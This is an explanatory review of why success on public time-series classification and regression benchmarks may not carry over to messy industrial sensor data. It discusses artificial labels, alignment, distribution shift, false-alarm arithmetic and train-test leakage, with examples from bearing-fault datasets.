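# Why success on public time-series benchmarks may not predict robustness on industrial data

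## What do the public benchmarks measure, and how does industrial data differ?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the pressure in a pipe read once a second. Time-series classification assigns a whole recording one of a fixed set of labels, such as "faulty" or "healthy". Extrinsic regression uses the recording to estimate a number other than a future value of the series, such as how many hours a bearing has left. Researchers compare methods for both tasks mostly on archives, public collections of ready-made datasets with fixed training and test sets. Data from factories, power plants and vehicle fleets is messier, and a method that performs best on the archives may not work as well on it.

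*The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke et al., 2026) describes an archive dataset called AutomotiveRoadTrials. The data come from test drives in a 2002 Renault Twingo, some with deliberate faults, and consist of eight signals from the diagnostic port, such as engine speed, coolant temperature and throttle position. The archive version has 230 windows of 300 seconds each, 153 for training and 77 for testing. Each window has a single label, fault or no fault.

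By contrast, *The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) presents the log of a single compressor on the roof of a metro train in Porto. The log has 20 variables, nominally read once a second from January to June 2022, and 10,979,547 rows. Those six months contain about 15.6 million seconds, so roughly 30% of the seconds have no row. When the train enters a tunnel and loses the satellite signal, the system records its position as 0 instead of marking it as missing. The log is not divided into windows and has no labels. The maintenance reports list three failures, about 71 hours in total, but the times are approximate. The reports put the second failure between 14:54 and 15:24, while the paper describes large pressure drops between 12:00 and 14:00.

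The way such a log is turned into a dataset affects what it can test. A later study, *An explainable machine learning framework for railway predictive maintenance*, kept only the readings from the day before each failure to the day after. This discards most of the normal operation, during which a deployed model could raise false alarms.

### The format

An archive dataset is a list of n pairs, D = {(X₁, y₁), …, (Xₙ, yₙ)}. Each case Xᵢ has d channels with m time points in each, and exactly one target yᵢ. If all cases have the same length, the inputs form an n × d × m array, which is 230 × 8 × 300 for AutomotiveRoadTrials. The target is one of K labels in classification and a real number in extrinsic regression. *Unsupervised Feature Based Algorithms for Time Series Extrinsic Regression* (Guijo-Rubio, Middlehurst and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of estimating the potassium in soil from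 a cheap spectral measurement instead of a slow laboratory test. The word "extrinsic" distinguishes this task from forecasting, where "time series regression" already means predicting the next values of a series from a sliding window.

The Porto log is one series with d = 20 variables and about 11 million time points. To turn it into n labelled examples, someone must first choose a window length m and assign each window a label y.

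Other industrial sources also lack a uniform series length or regular sampling intervals. Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *SCANIA Component X dataset*, released readings from an anonymous engine part across a fleet of trucks, each of which reports at its own uneven intervals. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), who modelled the same data in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, therefore had to give every truck its own series length. Even the sensors on one machine may not share a series length. *Implementing CPSLint* (2026), which presents a tool for checking industrial data, describes sensors that each record at whatever frequency the device supports, with a separate log of when tasks start and stop. A gap between records also need not mean that a reading was lost. In *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a dataset from a laboratory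 production line, the system queried its robot every second but stored a record only when something had changed.

Published industrial datasets have usually had some cleaning too. In *3W Dataset 2.0.0*, Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues (2025) deliberately left stuck and missing channels untreated in oil-well recordings from the Brazilian company Petrobras. About a fifth of the channels in the real recordings are frozen at one value. The share across the whole collection is just under a tenth, because half of it is simulated or hand-drawn and has no frozen channels. But the real readings had already been linearly interpolated to exactly one per second, so the original timing is lost.

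### The archives

According to *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018), most papers in the field's first decade tested on a single artificial dataset that their authors had made, so nobody could compare two methods. To fix this, Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside (UCR) released 16 datasets in 2002. The University of East Anglia (UEA) followed in 2018 with a multi-channel counterpart.

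| Archive | Datasets | Task |
|---|---|---|
| UCR | 16 (2002), then 45, 85 (2015) and 128 (2018) | Classification, one channel |
| UEA | 30 (2018) | Classification, several channels |
| Extrinsic regression archive | 19 at first, 63 since 2023 | Regression |
| MONSTER | 29 (2025) | Classification, very large datasets |
| Multiverse | 133 (2026) | Classification, several channels |

*MONSTER* (Dempster, Foumani and colleagues, 2025) was created in response to the small size of existing datasets. The median training set among 142 standard single-channel datasets has 217 examples, while the MONSTER datasets contain from 10,299 to more than 59 million series. Multiverse combines the UEA archive, 18 of the MONSTER datasets and several specialised collections. Its 133 problems are concentrated in a few areas. More than three quarters concern body movement, other motion or medical signals, and 11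 fall under "sensor", the category that covers industrial and environmental recordings.

The curators also cleaned and standardized the data. Bagnall, Dau and colleagues formatted all datasets in *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* to equal length and included no series with missing values. In the archive's Epilepsy dataset, volunteers walked, ran, sawed wood or mimicked a seizure for 30 seconds to about two minutes, and the archive keeps roughly 13 seconds of each recording. MONSTER's builders interpolated irregular series and resampled channels recorded at different rates.

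Multiverse does include some irregular data. Middlehurst and colleagues count nine datasets with series of unequal length (four of them from the original UEA set) and five with missing values, and they release a cleaned version of each of these 14, which brings the total to 147. This is reasonable, since many methods cannot handle such data and a shared cleaned version is better than everyone improvising. But their baseline experiments used the cleaned versions where these existed, so the published scores measure performance on data whose missing values and unequal lengths had already been dealt with.

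### From a score to a ranking

A researcher with a new classifier trains it on each dataset's training set and measures its accuracy, the share of test cases it labels correctly. For regression, the usual measure is root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. The UCR archive has always had one predefined split into training and test data per dataset. Dau and colleagues defend this because it makes results exactly reproducible. If a second team runs the same deterministic method and gets a different number, they know something is wrong and can look for it.

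Dau and colleagues recommend comparing methods over many datasets by rank instead of raw accuracy. If method j has rank rᵢⱼ on dataset i, where 1 is best, its average rank over N datasets is Rⱼ = (r₁ⱼ + … + r_Nⱼ) / N. A Friedman test checks whether the ranks differ by more than chance would produce. Wilcoxon signed-rank tests then compare the methods in pairs, with Holm's correction for the number of comparisons. The results are shown in a "critical difference diagram", which places the methods on a line at their average ranks and uses a bar to join those that the testing does not find significantly different.

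Ranking classifiers by accuracy discards the size of the differences between them. Middlehurst and colleagues collected published accuracies for six classifiers on 25 UEA datasets. On EthanolConcentration, where the task is to detect diluted spirits through the bottle, the ensemble HIVE-COTE 2.0 comes first with 77.2% and the transformer ConvTran comes third with 36.1%. On PenDigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, HIVE-COTE 2.0 scores 97.9%, one percentage point behind the winner, and comes fifth. It therefore loses more places for a one-point deficit than ConvTran does for a 41-point deficit. Over all 25 datasets, ConvTran has the best average rank (2.62), but HIVE-COTE 2.0 comes first on more datasets than any other method, and the difference between the two is not significant in a Wilcoxon test. Either could be called "state of the art", depending on whether the reader counts average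 rank or first places.

Small test sets add noise to accuracy scores. StandWalkJump, one of those 25, has 15 test cases, so a single case moves the accuracy by almost seven points. Dau and colleagues once heard from a researcher whose results for a fully deterministic method differed from theirs by up to 6% on some datasets, because one side had rounded the data to six decimal places and the other to eight.

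The choice of datasets matters more than either. To show how much it matters, Dau and colleagues invented a method that deletes the first quarter of every series and otherwise changes nothing. It beats the standard baseline on all 20 of a hand-picked set of UCR datasets, but if a win means at least one percentage point, it wins on only 19 of the full 85 and loses or draws on the other 66. Researchers do test on subsets. The 54 new multi-channel classifiers that Middlehurst and colleagues found in the 2025 literature were evaluated on an average of 19 of the 30 UEA datasets.

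### What a test score assumes

A test score estimates how often the model will be right on future cases. The estimate is valid if the training, test and future cases are all independent draws from the same joint distribution, P(X, Y), of recordings and targets. (Independence fails if the training and test sets share information, which is called leakage.) Under that assumption, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/t) for t test cases and a true accuracy of p. For the 77 test windows of AutomotiveRoadTrials and an accuracy of 90%, it is 3.4 percentage points. More test windows would shrink this error, but windows from the same test drives would not measure the model's accuracy on a different car.

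Distribution shift is a difference between P(X, Y) in the training data and P(X, Y) in the data the model is used on. The joint distribution factors as both P(X) · P(Y | X) and P(Y) · P(X | Y), so a shift can involve a change in the distribution of X, the distribution of Y, or the relationship between them.

P(X), the distribution of inputs, can change while the correct output for any given input stays the same. The oil wells of Vargas and colleagues pass through operating states such as open, shut in, depressurising and restarting. A model trained mostly on open wells will see combinations of pressure and valve position that were rare in training during a season of shutdowns. The UCR curators rescaled their series to zero mean and unit standard deviation to handle this sort of change. In GunPoint, where actors either draw a gun or point a finger, Dau and colleagues imagine collecting more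 test data a week later with the camera zoomed in. Rescaling would remove the effect of the zoom. On the Porto compressor, however, rescaling could do harm, because the motor draws about 4 amperes when it runs without load and about 7 under load, and two steady windows at those levels look identical once the mean is removed.

P(Y) can change, meaning that faults become more or less common while each fault looks the same as before. About 9.6% of the SCANIA training trucks had the component repaired, but Kharazian and colleagues altered the repair rates before release for confidentiality, so the rate in the real fleet would differ from the one a model was tuned to. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failing trucks and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. At the published rate, about half of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of trucks fail, one alarm in twelve is correct. Accuracy is 90% in both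 cases, so it would not reveal a drop in correct alarms that a workshop manager would soon notice.

P(Y | X) can change, so that the same reading means something different. This is the worst of the three for a fixed model, because the relationship it learned no longer holds. The SCANIA counters accumulate over a truck's life, and Kharazian and colleagues report that an update to the control unit's software can reset them. After a reset, a low count may belong to a badly worn part. They corrected most of these resets before release, but Dimidov and colleagues still found abrupt, lasting drops in the published series and attributed them to software updates or lost connections. Dimidov and colleagues repaired the series by adding the size of each drop back to all later readings, which works if one knows that the counter can only go up.

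Which of these cases applies depends on what the sensors record. A fall in pressure is normal in a well that the operator has shut down, but it can be a sign of a fault in an open well. If the inputs include the valve positions, an increase in shutdowns changes only P(X). Without the valve positions, the same increase changes P(Y | X), because a fall in pressure is now less likely to indicate a fault.

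### Three claims

People use archive scores to support three different claims, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

One claim is that the model will be right about nine times in ten on further recordings from the same source. A clean train-test split and a sufficiently large test set are enough to support this claim.

Another claim is that method A is generally better than method B. The sample for this claim consists of datasets rather than recordings, and the conclusion applies only to problems that resemble those in the archive. Dempster and colleagues doubt that it applies very widely. They argue that someone classifying brain recordings should want the method that does best on brain recordings, whatever its average performance on other data. They also show that the ranking of two methods can reverse without any shift in the data. On satellite data, a simple network with random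 filters makes fewer errors than a conventional two-layer network when training examples are few, but more when they are plentiful.

The claim that matters most to industry is that a model is robust in use, meaning that its error stays tolerable when P(X, Y) changes. Middlehurst and colleagues suggest that archives give later users more confidence that reported performance will carry over to their own applications, which may well be true where the application resembles the archive. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of all 128 UCR datasets in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*. They accept the archive for comparing algorithms but reject its overall ranking as a measure of readiness for deployment. The claims do get mixed up in practice. For example, *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2026) introduces MONSTER as a benchmark designed to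 evaluate "scalability and robustness", although Dempster and colleagues describe its purpose as learning from large quantities of data.

A simple measure of robustness is degradation, the error under a fault or shift divided by the error on clean data. A clean test set measures only the denominator. Suppose method A has 2% error on clean data and 20% with a failing sensor, while method B has 5% and 10%. A has the lower error on the archive but a degradation of 10. B has a degradation of 2 and is the better choice for a plant where sensors fail often.

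## Do the benchmark tasks resemble the tasks that industry has?

How well an archive score predicts performance in a factory depends partly on the task the classifier was tested on. In their audit of the UCR archive, Swelam and colleagues also checked who had decided on the labels. They concluded that 52 of the 128 datasets have no real prediction problem behind the label, and that only 38 combine a real task with measurements taken over time.

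### Where the labels came from

For each dataset, the auditors first recorded whether the study that produced the data had a classification task. They counted the task as real if somebody outside the paper needed the prediction. They then compared the study's labels with the archive's. A dataset failed if the original study had no classification task, if someone staged or simulated the data to demonstrate a method, or if the archive's label was not the one the study was about. The auditors checked for leakage separately.

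AI agents did most of the reading. One agent drafted each entry from the source publication and had to quote the sentences supporting its verdict. Another checked the draft against the sources, and two more, running on Claude Opus and GPT Astra, worked out every verdict again from the records. The human authors decided cases where the agents disagreed or confidence was low. A mistake shared by all the agents could have gone unnoticed, but the authors released the evidence for every entry so anyone can check it.

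They found four ways in which a label can be artificial:

| Origin of the label | Datasets | Example | Original purpose of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute of the recording | 13 | ItalyPowerDemand: cold or warm season | Records of electricity demand, without classes |
| The identity of the source | 14 | CinCECGTorso: which of four people | Finding the place and extent of heart damage |
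| A task the curators substituted or invented | 13 | HouseTwenty: whole-house power or the sum of two appliances | Monitoring household electricity use |
| Staged or simulated data | 17 | ShapeletSim: which of two shapes is hidden in noise | Demonstrating one type of classifier |

The numbers add up to 57 because five datasets belong in two rows.

The clearest mismatch involves vital-sign recordings from 52 pigs, taken before and after researchers induced bleeding. The data come from *Classification of Time Sequences using Graphs of Temporal Constraints* (Guillame-Bert and Dubrawski, 2017), where the task was to detect the bleeding from the signals. That task resembles many industrial problems, in which a fault develops while the sensors keep recording. Dau and colleagues made three UCR datasets from these recordings, one each for airway pressure, arterial pressure and central venous pressure,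 but used the pig's number as the label. For each pig, the training set has the first 2,000 readings from before the injury and the first 2,000 from after it, and the test set has the next two segments of 2,000 readings from each period. A classifier can therefore score 100% by identifying the pig, even if it can't detect bleeding.

The industrial equivalent would be to label vibration recordings with the pump's serial number. A model could do very well by learning the quirks of each pump, but a fault detector has to ignore those quirks to work on a pump that was not in its training data.

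Dau and colleagues call the pig datasets "interesting and challenging", and they are hard for some methods. In *Back to Basics* (Dhariyal, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023), four standard models that treat each time step as an unrelated variable average between 5% and 16% accuracy on them. MiniRocket, a fast classifier that applies many fixed convolution filters to a series and trains a simple model on the results, averages 94%. This large difference is in how well the algorithms recognise pigs, and it may not carry over to industrial tasks.

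Several datasets that sound industrial are also among the 52. Trace contains simulated plant faults from only four of the original sixteen classes. ChlorineConcentration comes from a simulation built to test methods for filling in missing values, and nobody has documented what the dataset's three classes mean. In MoteStrain, the task is to tell a humidity sensor from a temperature sensor, which a plant engineer would normally know from the sensor's name. The two freezer datasets contain the power use of two freezers in one house, and the classifier has to identify which freezer each series came from.

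The figure of 52 depends on a strict reading of where a label came from. The three AllGestureWiimote datasets count as artificial because the original study was about identifying the user, while the archive's label is the gesture. But recognising gestures is a practical task, arguably more practical than identifying the user. Swelam and colleagues accept that a derived label does not by itself make a task invalid. On the other hand, they counted as real four datasets whose task or label is undocumented.

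Half of the 76 datasets that pass are spectra or outlines of leaves and bones, so their values are ordered by wavelength or by position along the contour, not by time. The other 38 are real tasks on temporal data. They include FordA, which consists of engine noise, but many come from medicine or motion recording rather than industry.

The artificial tasks also have too much influence on an overall ranking because some of them share a source. The three pig datasets come from one experiment with the same animals, yet a method that is good at recognising pigs gets credit for three separate wins. The significance tests that researchers run on archive results wrongly treat these datasets as independent samples.

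### Does the order of the readings matter?

Even a dataset with a sensible label may not test what it appears to test. One would expect a time-series task to depend on the order of the readings. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, checked this on the 112 UCR datasets with series of equal length. Their permutation test works as follows:

1. Choose one random order π of the time steps 1, …, m.
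2. Rearrange every series in the dataset, training and test alike, in that same order, so that the new value at step t is x′ₜ = x_π(t).
3. Train and test the classifier on the original data and on the shuffled data, with five runs of each, and calculate the mean accuracies a and a′ and the standard deviations s and s′.
4. Treat the order as unimportant if |a − a′| ≤ s + s′.

For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original data and 88.5% on the shuffled data, each with a standard deviation of one point, would count as unaffected because the 1.5-point difference is within the 2-point allowance.

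MiniRocket's accuracy stayed within this allowance on 38 of the 112 datasets. Zhang and colleagues got almost the same count, 36, with Catch22, a quite different method that uses 22 summary statistics. Doubling the allowance raises the counts to 55 for MiniRocket and 56 for Catch22.

The shuffle destroys any shape in the series. A smooth rise followed by a sharp fall becomes a jumble, and a convolution filter designed to respond to neighbouring readings now gets readings from unrelated moments. But the shuffle puts every series in the same new order, so readings from the same original step still line up across the series. If a high value at step 40 indicates class A, and the shuffle moves step 40 to step 7, a high value at step 7 now indicates class A.

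The order of the columns doesn't matter in an ordinary table, such as one used to predict house prices from floor area and building age. A set of time series becomes such a table when the recordings are aligned, meaning that a given time step always corresponds to the same stage of the event. In Strawberry, a dataset of food spectra, the hundredth value is always the measurement at the same wavelength. GunPoint is similar because its makers used a metronome to time both the actor's movements and the start and end of each recording, so reading 40 falls at about the same stage of the movement every time.

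Windows cut from most industrial logs are not aligned. A window from the log of the Porto metro compressor can begin while the motor is idling or halfway through a load cycle, so its fortieth reading has no fixed meaning. But if the controller of a stamping press triggers the recorder at the same point of each stroke, the recordings are aligned, and a tabular model would be a sensible choice.

The permutation test's allowance is wider on datasets where accuracy varies a lot between runs, so a noisy dataset can pass even if order matters somewhat. The classifier is also trained from scratch on the shuffled data, so the test shows that the label can be recovered without the order, not that MiniRocket ignored the order in the original series.

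Dhariyal and colleagues had reached a similar result with a different method. On 109 UCR datasets, they compared the best of four tabular models with the best of three classifiers from the ROCKET family, which includes MiniRocket. The tabular model matched or beat the ROCKET classifier on about 19% of the datasets and came within ten percentage points on another 31%. They picked the best model in each group by its test score, which nobody can do in practice, so an engineer who must choose one model beforehand might see different results.

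Their averages by type of data are more encouraging for industry, because methods designed for time series seem to help on the parts of the archive closest to industrial measurement. On the 20 datasets classed as "sensor", MultiRocket averages 87% and random forest, the strongest tabular model there, averages 76%. On eight datasets of electrical devices, the figures are 77% and 62%. Tabular models do better on eight datasets of spectra, where the best one averages 90% and the best ROCKET variant 86%.

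A classifier can also succeed without using the order of the readings or relying on alignment. In *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, Henderson and Fulcher (2026) described each series by 101 quantiles, including its minimum, median and maximum. Rearranging the readings does not change the quantiles, even if each series is shuffled differently. On four of 124 problems, the quantiles beat all six specialised feature collections in the comparison. Three of the four, OliveOil, EthanolLevel and Meat, are spectra of food or drink.

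The fourth is PigArtPressure, the arterial pressure of the pigs. A model can do well on it using only the distribution of the values, with no information about when they occurred. Henderson and Fulcher rescaled every series first, so the pigs differ in the shape of the distribution and not just in their average pressure. The tabular models in *Back to Basics* did very badly on the pig data because heartbeats and breaths do not line up from one piece to the next, but that does not mean the arterial pressure task requires recognizing temporal patterns.

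These cases are a minority. Simple baselines made from quantiles, frequency components or both stood out on 11 of the 124 problems, meaning that their accuracy was more than one standard deviation above the average of the six collections. A baseline may still have been competitive on some of the other 113.

### What happens when the pattern moves

If alignment makes the archive easier, removing it should show which classifiers relied on it. Zhang and colleagues built UCR Augmented, a version of the archive, for this purpose. They padded the series with random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step (wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + εₜ). The padding is 10% to 50% as long as the original series and contains no information about the class.

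Suppose a series of 100 readings has a telltale bump at step 40. With 30 steps of padding in front, the bump moves to step 70. In another series with 12 steps of padding, it moves to step 52. The bump's shape is unchanged, but a model that learned to detect it at step 40 will miss it.

Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers from seven families, and the ranking changed considerably. Rotation Forest and the canonical interval forest (CIF) lost the most accuracy. Rotation Forest is a tabular method that combines groups of columns into new variables and trains decision trees on them, so it depends on each column keeping its meaning. CIF calculates summary statistics over intervals with fixed start and end points, and these statistics are of little use once the pattern has moved outside the intervals.

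The shapelet transform classifier lost the least. It slides each shapelet, a short pattern typical of a class, along the whole series and records the distance at the best match, wherever that occurs. MiniRocket and WEASEL also lost little. MiniRocket records how often each filter gives a strong response anywhere in the series, and WEASEL cuts the series into short windows, turns them into "words" and counts how often each one appears.

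Rotation Forest's loss is notable because the method looks strong on the ordinary archive. In the UCR paper, Dau and colleagues explain how to read a critical difference diagram with an example that ranks Rotation Forest first, although its lead over a tuned version of dynamic time warping, a classic method that stretches series to match them, was not significant. An engineer who chose Rotation Forest because of such a diagram would be relying on an alignment that the plant's data may not have.

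Doing well on UCR Augmented is still a modest achievement by industrial standards. Every padded series contains one complete pattern from a known class, and the random-walk padding does not look much like the signal from a compressor starting up or a valve closing. The padding tests whether a classifier tolerates a shift in time, but not whether it can tell a fault from another event that resembles one.

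### Patterns that someone has already cut out

This objection predates both the audit and the permutation test. In *Time Series Classification under More Realistic Assumptions* (2013), Hu, Chen and Keogh argued that published results were too optimistic because researchers relied on three assumptions: that there are plenty of perfectly aligned patterns to learn from, that the patterns all have the same length, and that every input belongs to one of the classifier's classes. Eamonn Keogh also founded the UCR archive.

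In most of the research that Hu and colleagues describe, a person had cut long recordings into neat examples, such as single heartbeats or complete steps. One activity dataset came with advice to discard all the transitions between activities. In a factory, the transitions would include start-ups and shutdowns, which an operator cannot discard. An archive score measures only how well a model classifies patterns that have already been extracted, and Hu and colleagues maintain that extracting them from the stream is generally much harder.

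Their alternative needs only rough labels, such as "this ten-minute recording is mostly walking". The algorithm searches the recording for short stretches that help to classify other data correctly and stores them in a small "dictionary". To classify new data, it finds the nearest match in the dictionary. If the distance to that match exceeds a threshold r, it labels the data "other".

Their example for the threshold would be familiar to anyone who works with industrial sensors. One patient's heart recording begins with a flat line because the machine was not yet plugged in. Other patients' recordings also have flat stretches. Without a threshold, a nearest-neighbour classifier could match these to the first recording and attribute any disconnected sensor to that patient.

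Hu and colleagues tested the method on about eight hours of data from people walking, cycling and resting. Using all the training data gave an error of 22.1%. A dictionary with 8.3% of the data reduced the error to 15.2%, and also allowing patterns to stretch or shrink by up to 15% reduced it to 8.5%. So assuming equal length had made the method much less accurate. On heart recordings from fifteen patients, the same two changes reduced the error from 10.2% to 7.6% and then to 3.5%.

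The threshold rejected 9.5% of the test pieces in the activity data and 4.8% in the heart data. The rejections that were inspected looked reasonable, but the labels were too rough to measure how many were correct. The threshold for heartbeats was set using hand gestures as examples of "other". Telling a gesture from a heartbeat is probably easier than telling an unfamiliar but harmless machine state from a fault.

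Even this study used convenient labels. In the heart experiment, the classes were the fifteen patients, because that made it possible to get large amounts of labelled data. As in the pig datasets, identity was substituted for diagnosis, though a cardiologist told the researchers that this was a perfect proxy for classifying types of heartbeat, and may have been right.

### When most windows contain nothing of interest

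The missing "none of these" class matters because it is usually the largest class in practice. The Cricket datasets in the UCR archive contain twelve umpire hand signals. Dau and colleagues note that the umpire is not signalling for perhaps 99% of a match, so a practical system would need a thirteenth class, which would be very large and very varied.

The effect on a fault detector is easy to calculate. Suppose a factory divides its sensor stream into one-minute windows, and one window in 1,000 contains a fault. The classifier detects 95% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of the healthy windows. In 100,000 windows, or about ten weeks, there are 100 faulty windows and it detects 95 of them. There are 99,900 healthy windows and it raises an alarm on 1,998. The share of alarms that are true is

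P(fault | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%.

Staff would have to handle about 29 false alarms a day. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and healthy windows, the same classifier is 96.5% accurate, and 98% of its alarms are true.

Even perfect detection would raise the share of true alarms to only 4.8%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%. Most archive datasets are too small to show whether a classifier has achieved that. If a classifier raises no false alarms on n healthy windows, its actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 healthy windows. AutomotiveRoadTrials, the dataset of faults in a Renault Twingo, has 77 test windows in total.

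False alarms tend to cluster, so requiring two positive windows in a row before sounding an alarm would remove fewer of them than it would if errors in successive windows were independent. If the classifier misclassifies an unusual cleaning cycle as a fault, it will probably keep doing so until the cycle ends. With independent errors, the rule would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.04% and detection to about 90%, and roughly 69% of alarms would be true.

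The 2% is also probably too low. An archive's healthy class contains the kinds of healthy data that its creators chose to include, so the false-alarm rate on that class is a poor guide to the rate during maintenance work, after a change of product or when a sensor is disconnected.

### The curators' reply

The curators of the UCR archive concede much of this in their 2018 paper (Dau et al.), which lists the three assumptions without trying to defend them. They answer "mea culpa" to the complaint that the origins of the data are poorly documented, and explain that the archive began as a small project for Keogh's own laboratory and nobody expected it to grow so large. For the 2018 expansion, they required new datasets to have a detailed description or a published source, and included some with series of unequal length.

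They call the criticism that the datasets do not reflect real-world problems "somewhat warranted". The collection leans towards Keogh's interests, such as insects and astronomy, and towards data that were easy to make. A laboratory with a cheap scanner can turn leaves into time series, whereas brain scans require equipment and expertise that the group did not have. They also say that they had always accepted any donated dataset, but few people offered, and most of the researchers they wrote to would not share their data. This explanation probably applies especially to industry, because companies have even more reason to keep their data private.

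*UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018), the guide that accompanies the data, says that one could consider accuracy on the archive "at best a poor proxy" for solving real-world problems. It describes the data format as very contrived and says that getting real data into that format is often much harder than the classification itself. It also lists the paper by Hu and colleagues as required reading.

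Neither group recommends abandoning the archive. Its curators say that researchers generally find it very useful, and Swelam and colleagues still consider it "a reasonable instrument for comparing algorithms". But the results on UCR Augmented suggest that the ranking of algorithms depends on whether the recordings are aligned. If a machine starts each recording at the same point in its cycle, the standard ranking may be a reasonable place to begin. The ranking on padded data is the better guide for a stream with no such trigger, and Rotation Forest's good results on the original archive are weak evidence that it will do well there.

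## How much of a high score comes from the way the data were split?

Besides the weakness in their labels, the pig datasets take their training and test pieces from the same recordings of the same animals. Swelam and colleagues looked for this kind of leakage in all 128 UCR datasets and found a problem in 41. They could not check another 65 because the necessary information is missing. They could confirm that the training and test data come from different relevant sources in only seven datasets. The remaining 15 are either computer-generated (eight) or made of different days or windows from one continuing process (seven).

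### Copies and shared sources

In 17 of the 41 datasets, at least one test series is identical to a training series. Crop, a set of satellite measurements of farmland, has the most copies, 2,753 among its 16,800 test series. MiniRocket labels 99.2% of those copies correctly, but only 72.2% of the other test series. Its score on the full test set is 76.6%, so the copies add about four points. Memorization may not explain the whole gap in accuracy, since the copied series may also be easier than average to classify.

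Copies affect a score less when the rest of the dataset is easy. In PowerCons, more than a third of the test series are copies, but MiniRocket gets 99.1% of the others right. In PEMS-SF, a traffic dataset from the UEA archive, 79 of the 173 test series are copies. MiniRocket gets all of these right and 68.1% of the rest, so the copies raise its overall score to 83%. Copies can also lower a score. In ElectricDevices, some identical series have different labels, and MiniRocket gets only 36.5% of the copied test series right, compared with 75.2% of the others.

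The other 24 datasets have no exact copies, but the same person, machine or recording supplied both training and test series. The clearest industrial case is Wafer, from semiconductor manufacturing. The archive treats the six sensor traces of each silicon wafer as separate cases and splits them without keeping traces from the same wafer together. Swelam and colleagues matched the cases to the raw files and found that 690 wafers and 99 of the 104 production runs appear in both the training and test sets. For every training case, the test set contains another sensor's trace of the same wafer. A high score on Wafer is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on the next production run.

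FordA, the engine-noise dataset whose labels passed the audit, is one of the 65 datasets that nobody can check, because its files do not identify the vehicle, test rig or recording session each series came from.

### Three ways to divide bearing data

The audit shows where leakage could occur, but it does not measure how much leakage adds to a score, except for the copies. The best measurements come from bearing-fault diagnosis. A rolling bearing has an inner and an outer ring, with balls between them and a cage that keeps the balls apart. Damage to any of these parts changes how the machine vibrates, and the classifier identifies the damaged part from the vibration.

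*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of dividing bearing recordings into training and test sets. A split by segment cuts each recording into short windows and divides the windows between the two sets. A split by operating condition puts all recordings made under one condition, such as a particular motor load, into the test set. This tests the model on a load it has not seen, but the same physical bearings usually ran at every load, so they appear in both sets. A split by bearing, a form of unit-wise split, keeps all recordings from each bearing in the same set.

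Recognising individual bearings helps a model because a bearing's identity often determines its label. In the most widely used dataset, from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), each damaged bearing has one artificial defect of one type and size. A model that has learned to recognise a bearing and its defect can label every recording of that bearing correctly, at any load. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which deep networks had 95% accuracy when the data were split by load and 53% when they were split by fault size. Because each damaged bearing has only one fault size, splitting by fault size also puts different damaged bearings in the training and test sets.

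The split does not separate the healthy bearings. CWRU has only one pair of them, so any split that puts healthy recordings from both bearings in both the training and test sets leaks information between the sets.

Segment splits inflate scores especially when the windows overlap. If each window starts one time step after the previous one, neighbours share all but one reading, and a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, report 99.9% accuracy on NASA bearing data with such a split and estimate that the true figure is between 20% and 60%.

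That example is weak evidence, though. The data come from a single run to failure, and the labels only mark position in that run, with the first 55% as class 0, the next 25% as class 1 and the rest as class 2. A window's neighbours in time nearly always have the same label, so copying the label of the most similar training window would give almost perfect accuracy. Even the corrected split puts different stretches of the same run into the training and test sets.

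### How leakage can pick the wrong model

Leakage can change how models rank, because it can raise some models' scores more than others. Vieira and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which this happens. It has 48 bearings, 24 healthy and 24 faulty, with 40 samples from each bearing. Each sample has 51 features. Three are fault features, which centre on 1.5 if the bearing is faulty and 0 if it is healthy. The other 48 are identity features, one for each bearing, which take a value around 8 for samples from that bearing. All features have random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

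The identity features are much the stronger signal, but they are useless for a bearing that the model has never seen. For a new bearing, the best possible rule is to average the three fault features and report a fault if the average is above 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5. Averaging N features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√N, which is 0.577 for three features. The threshold is then 0.75 / 0.577 ≈ 1.30 standard deviations from either centre. With a fault signal of size a, the highest achievable accuracy is

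Φ(a√N / 2) = Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) ≈ 90.3%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

Logistic regression exceeds this ceiling when the test samples come from the same bearings as the training samples, because it can give every identity feature its own weight and so memorise which bearings were faulty. Vieira and colleagues compared it with a decision tree limited to three levels of yes-or-no questions, each about a single feature. This tree cannot memorise many bearings, so as their number grows it has to use the fault features instead.

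Logistic regression scores higher than the tree on the leaked test, but the tree does better on new bearings when there are at least four training bearings. In that case, choosing by the leaked score would mean choosing the wrong model. Adding training bearings also reduces the effect of leakage on both models, because memorising each bearing separately helps less.

This example strongly favours memorisation because the identity signal is 8 and the fault signal is 1.5. The strength of the identity signal in real vibration data has to be measured.

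### The same model with a different test set

Earlier comparisons, including the one with scores of 95% and 53%, are confounded by the number of bearings in the training set. Switching from a split by load to a split by bearing removes some bearings from that set, so the second model learns from fewer and might do worse for that reason alone.

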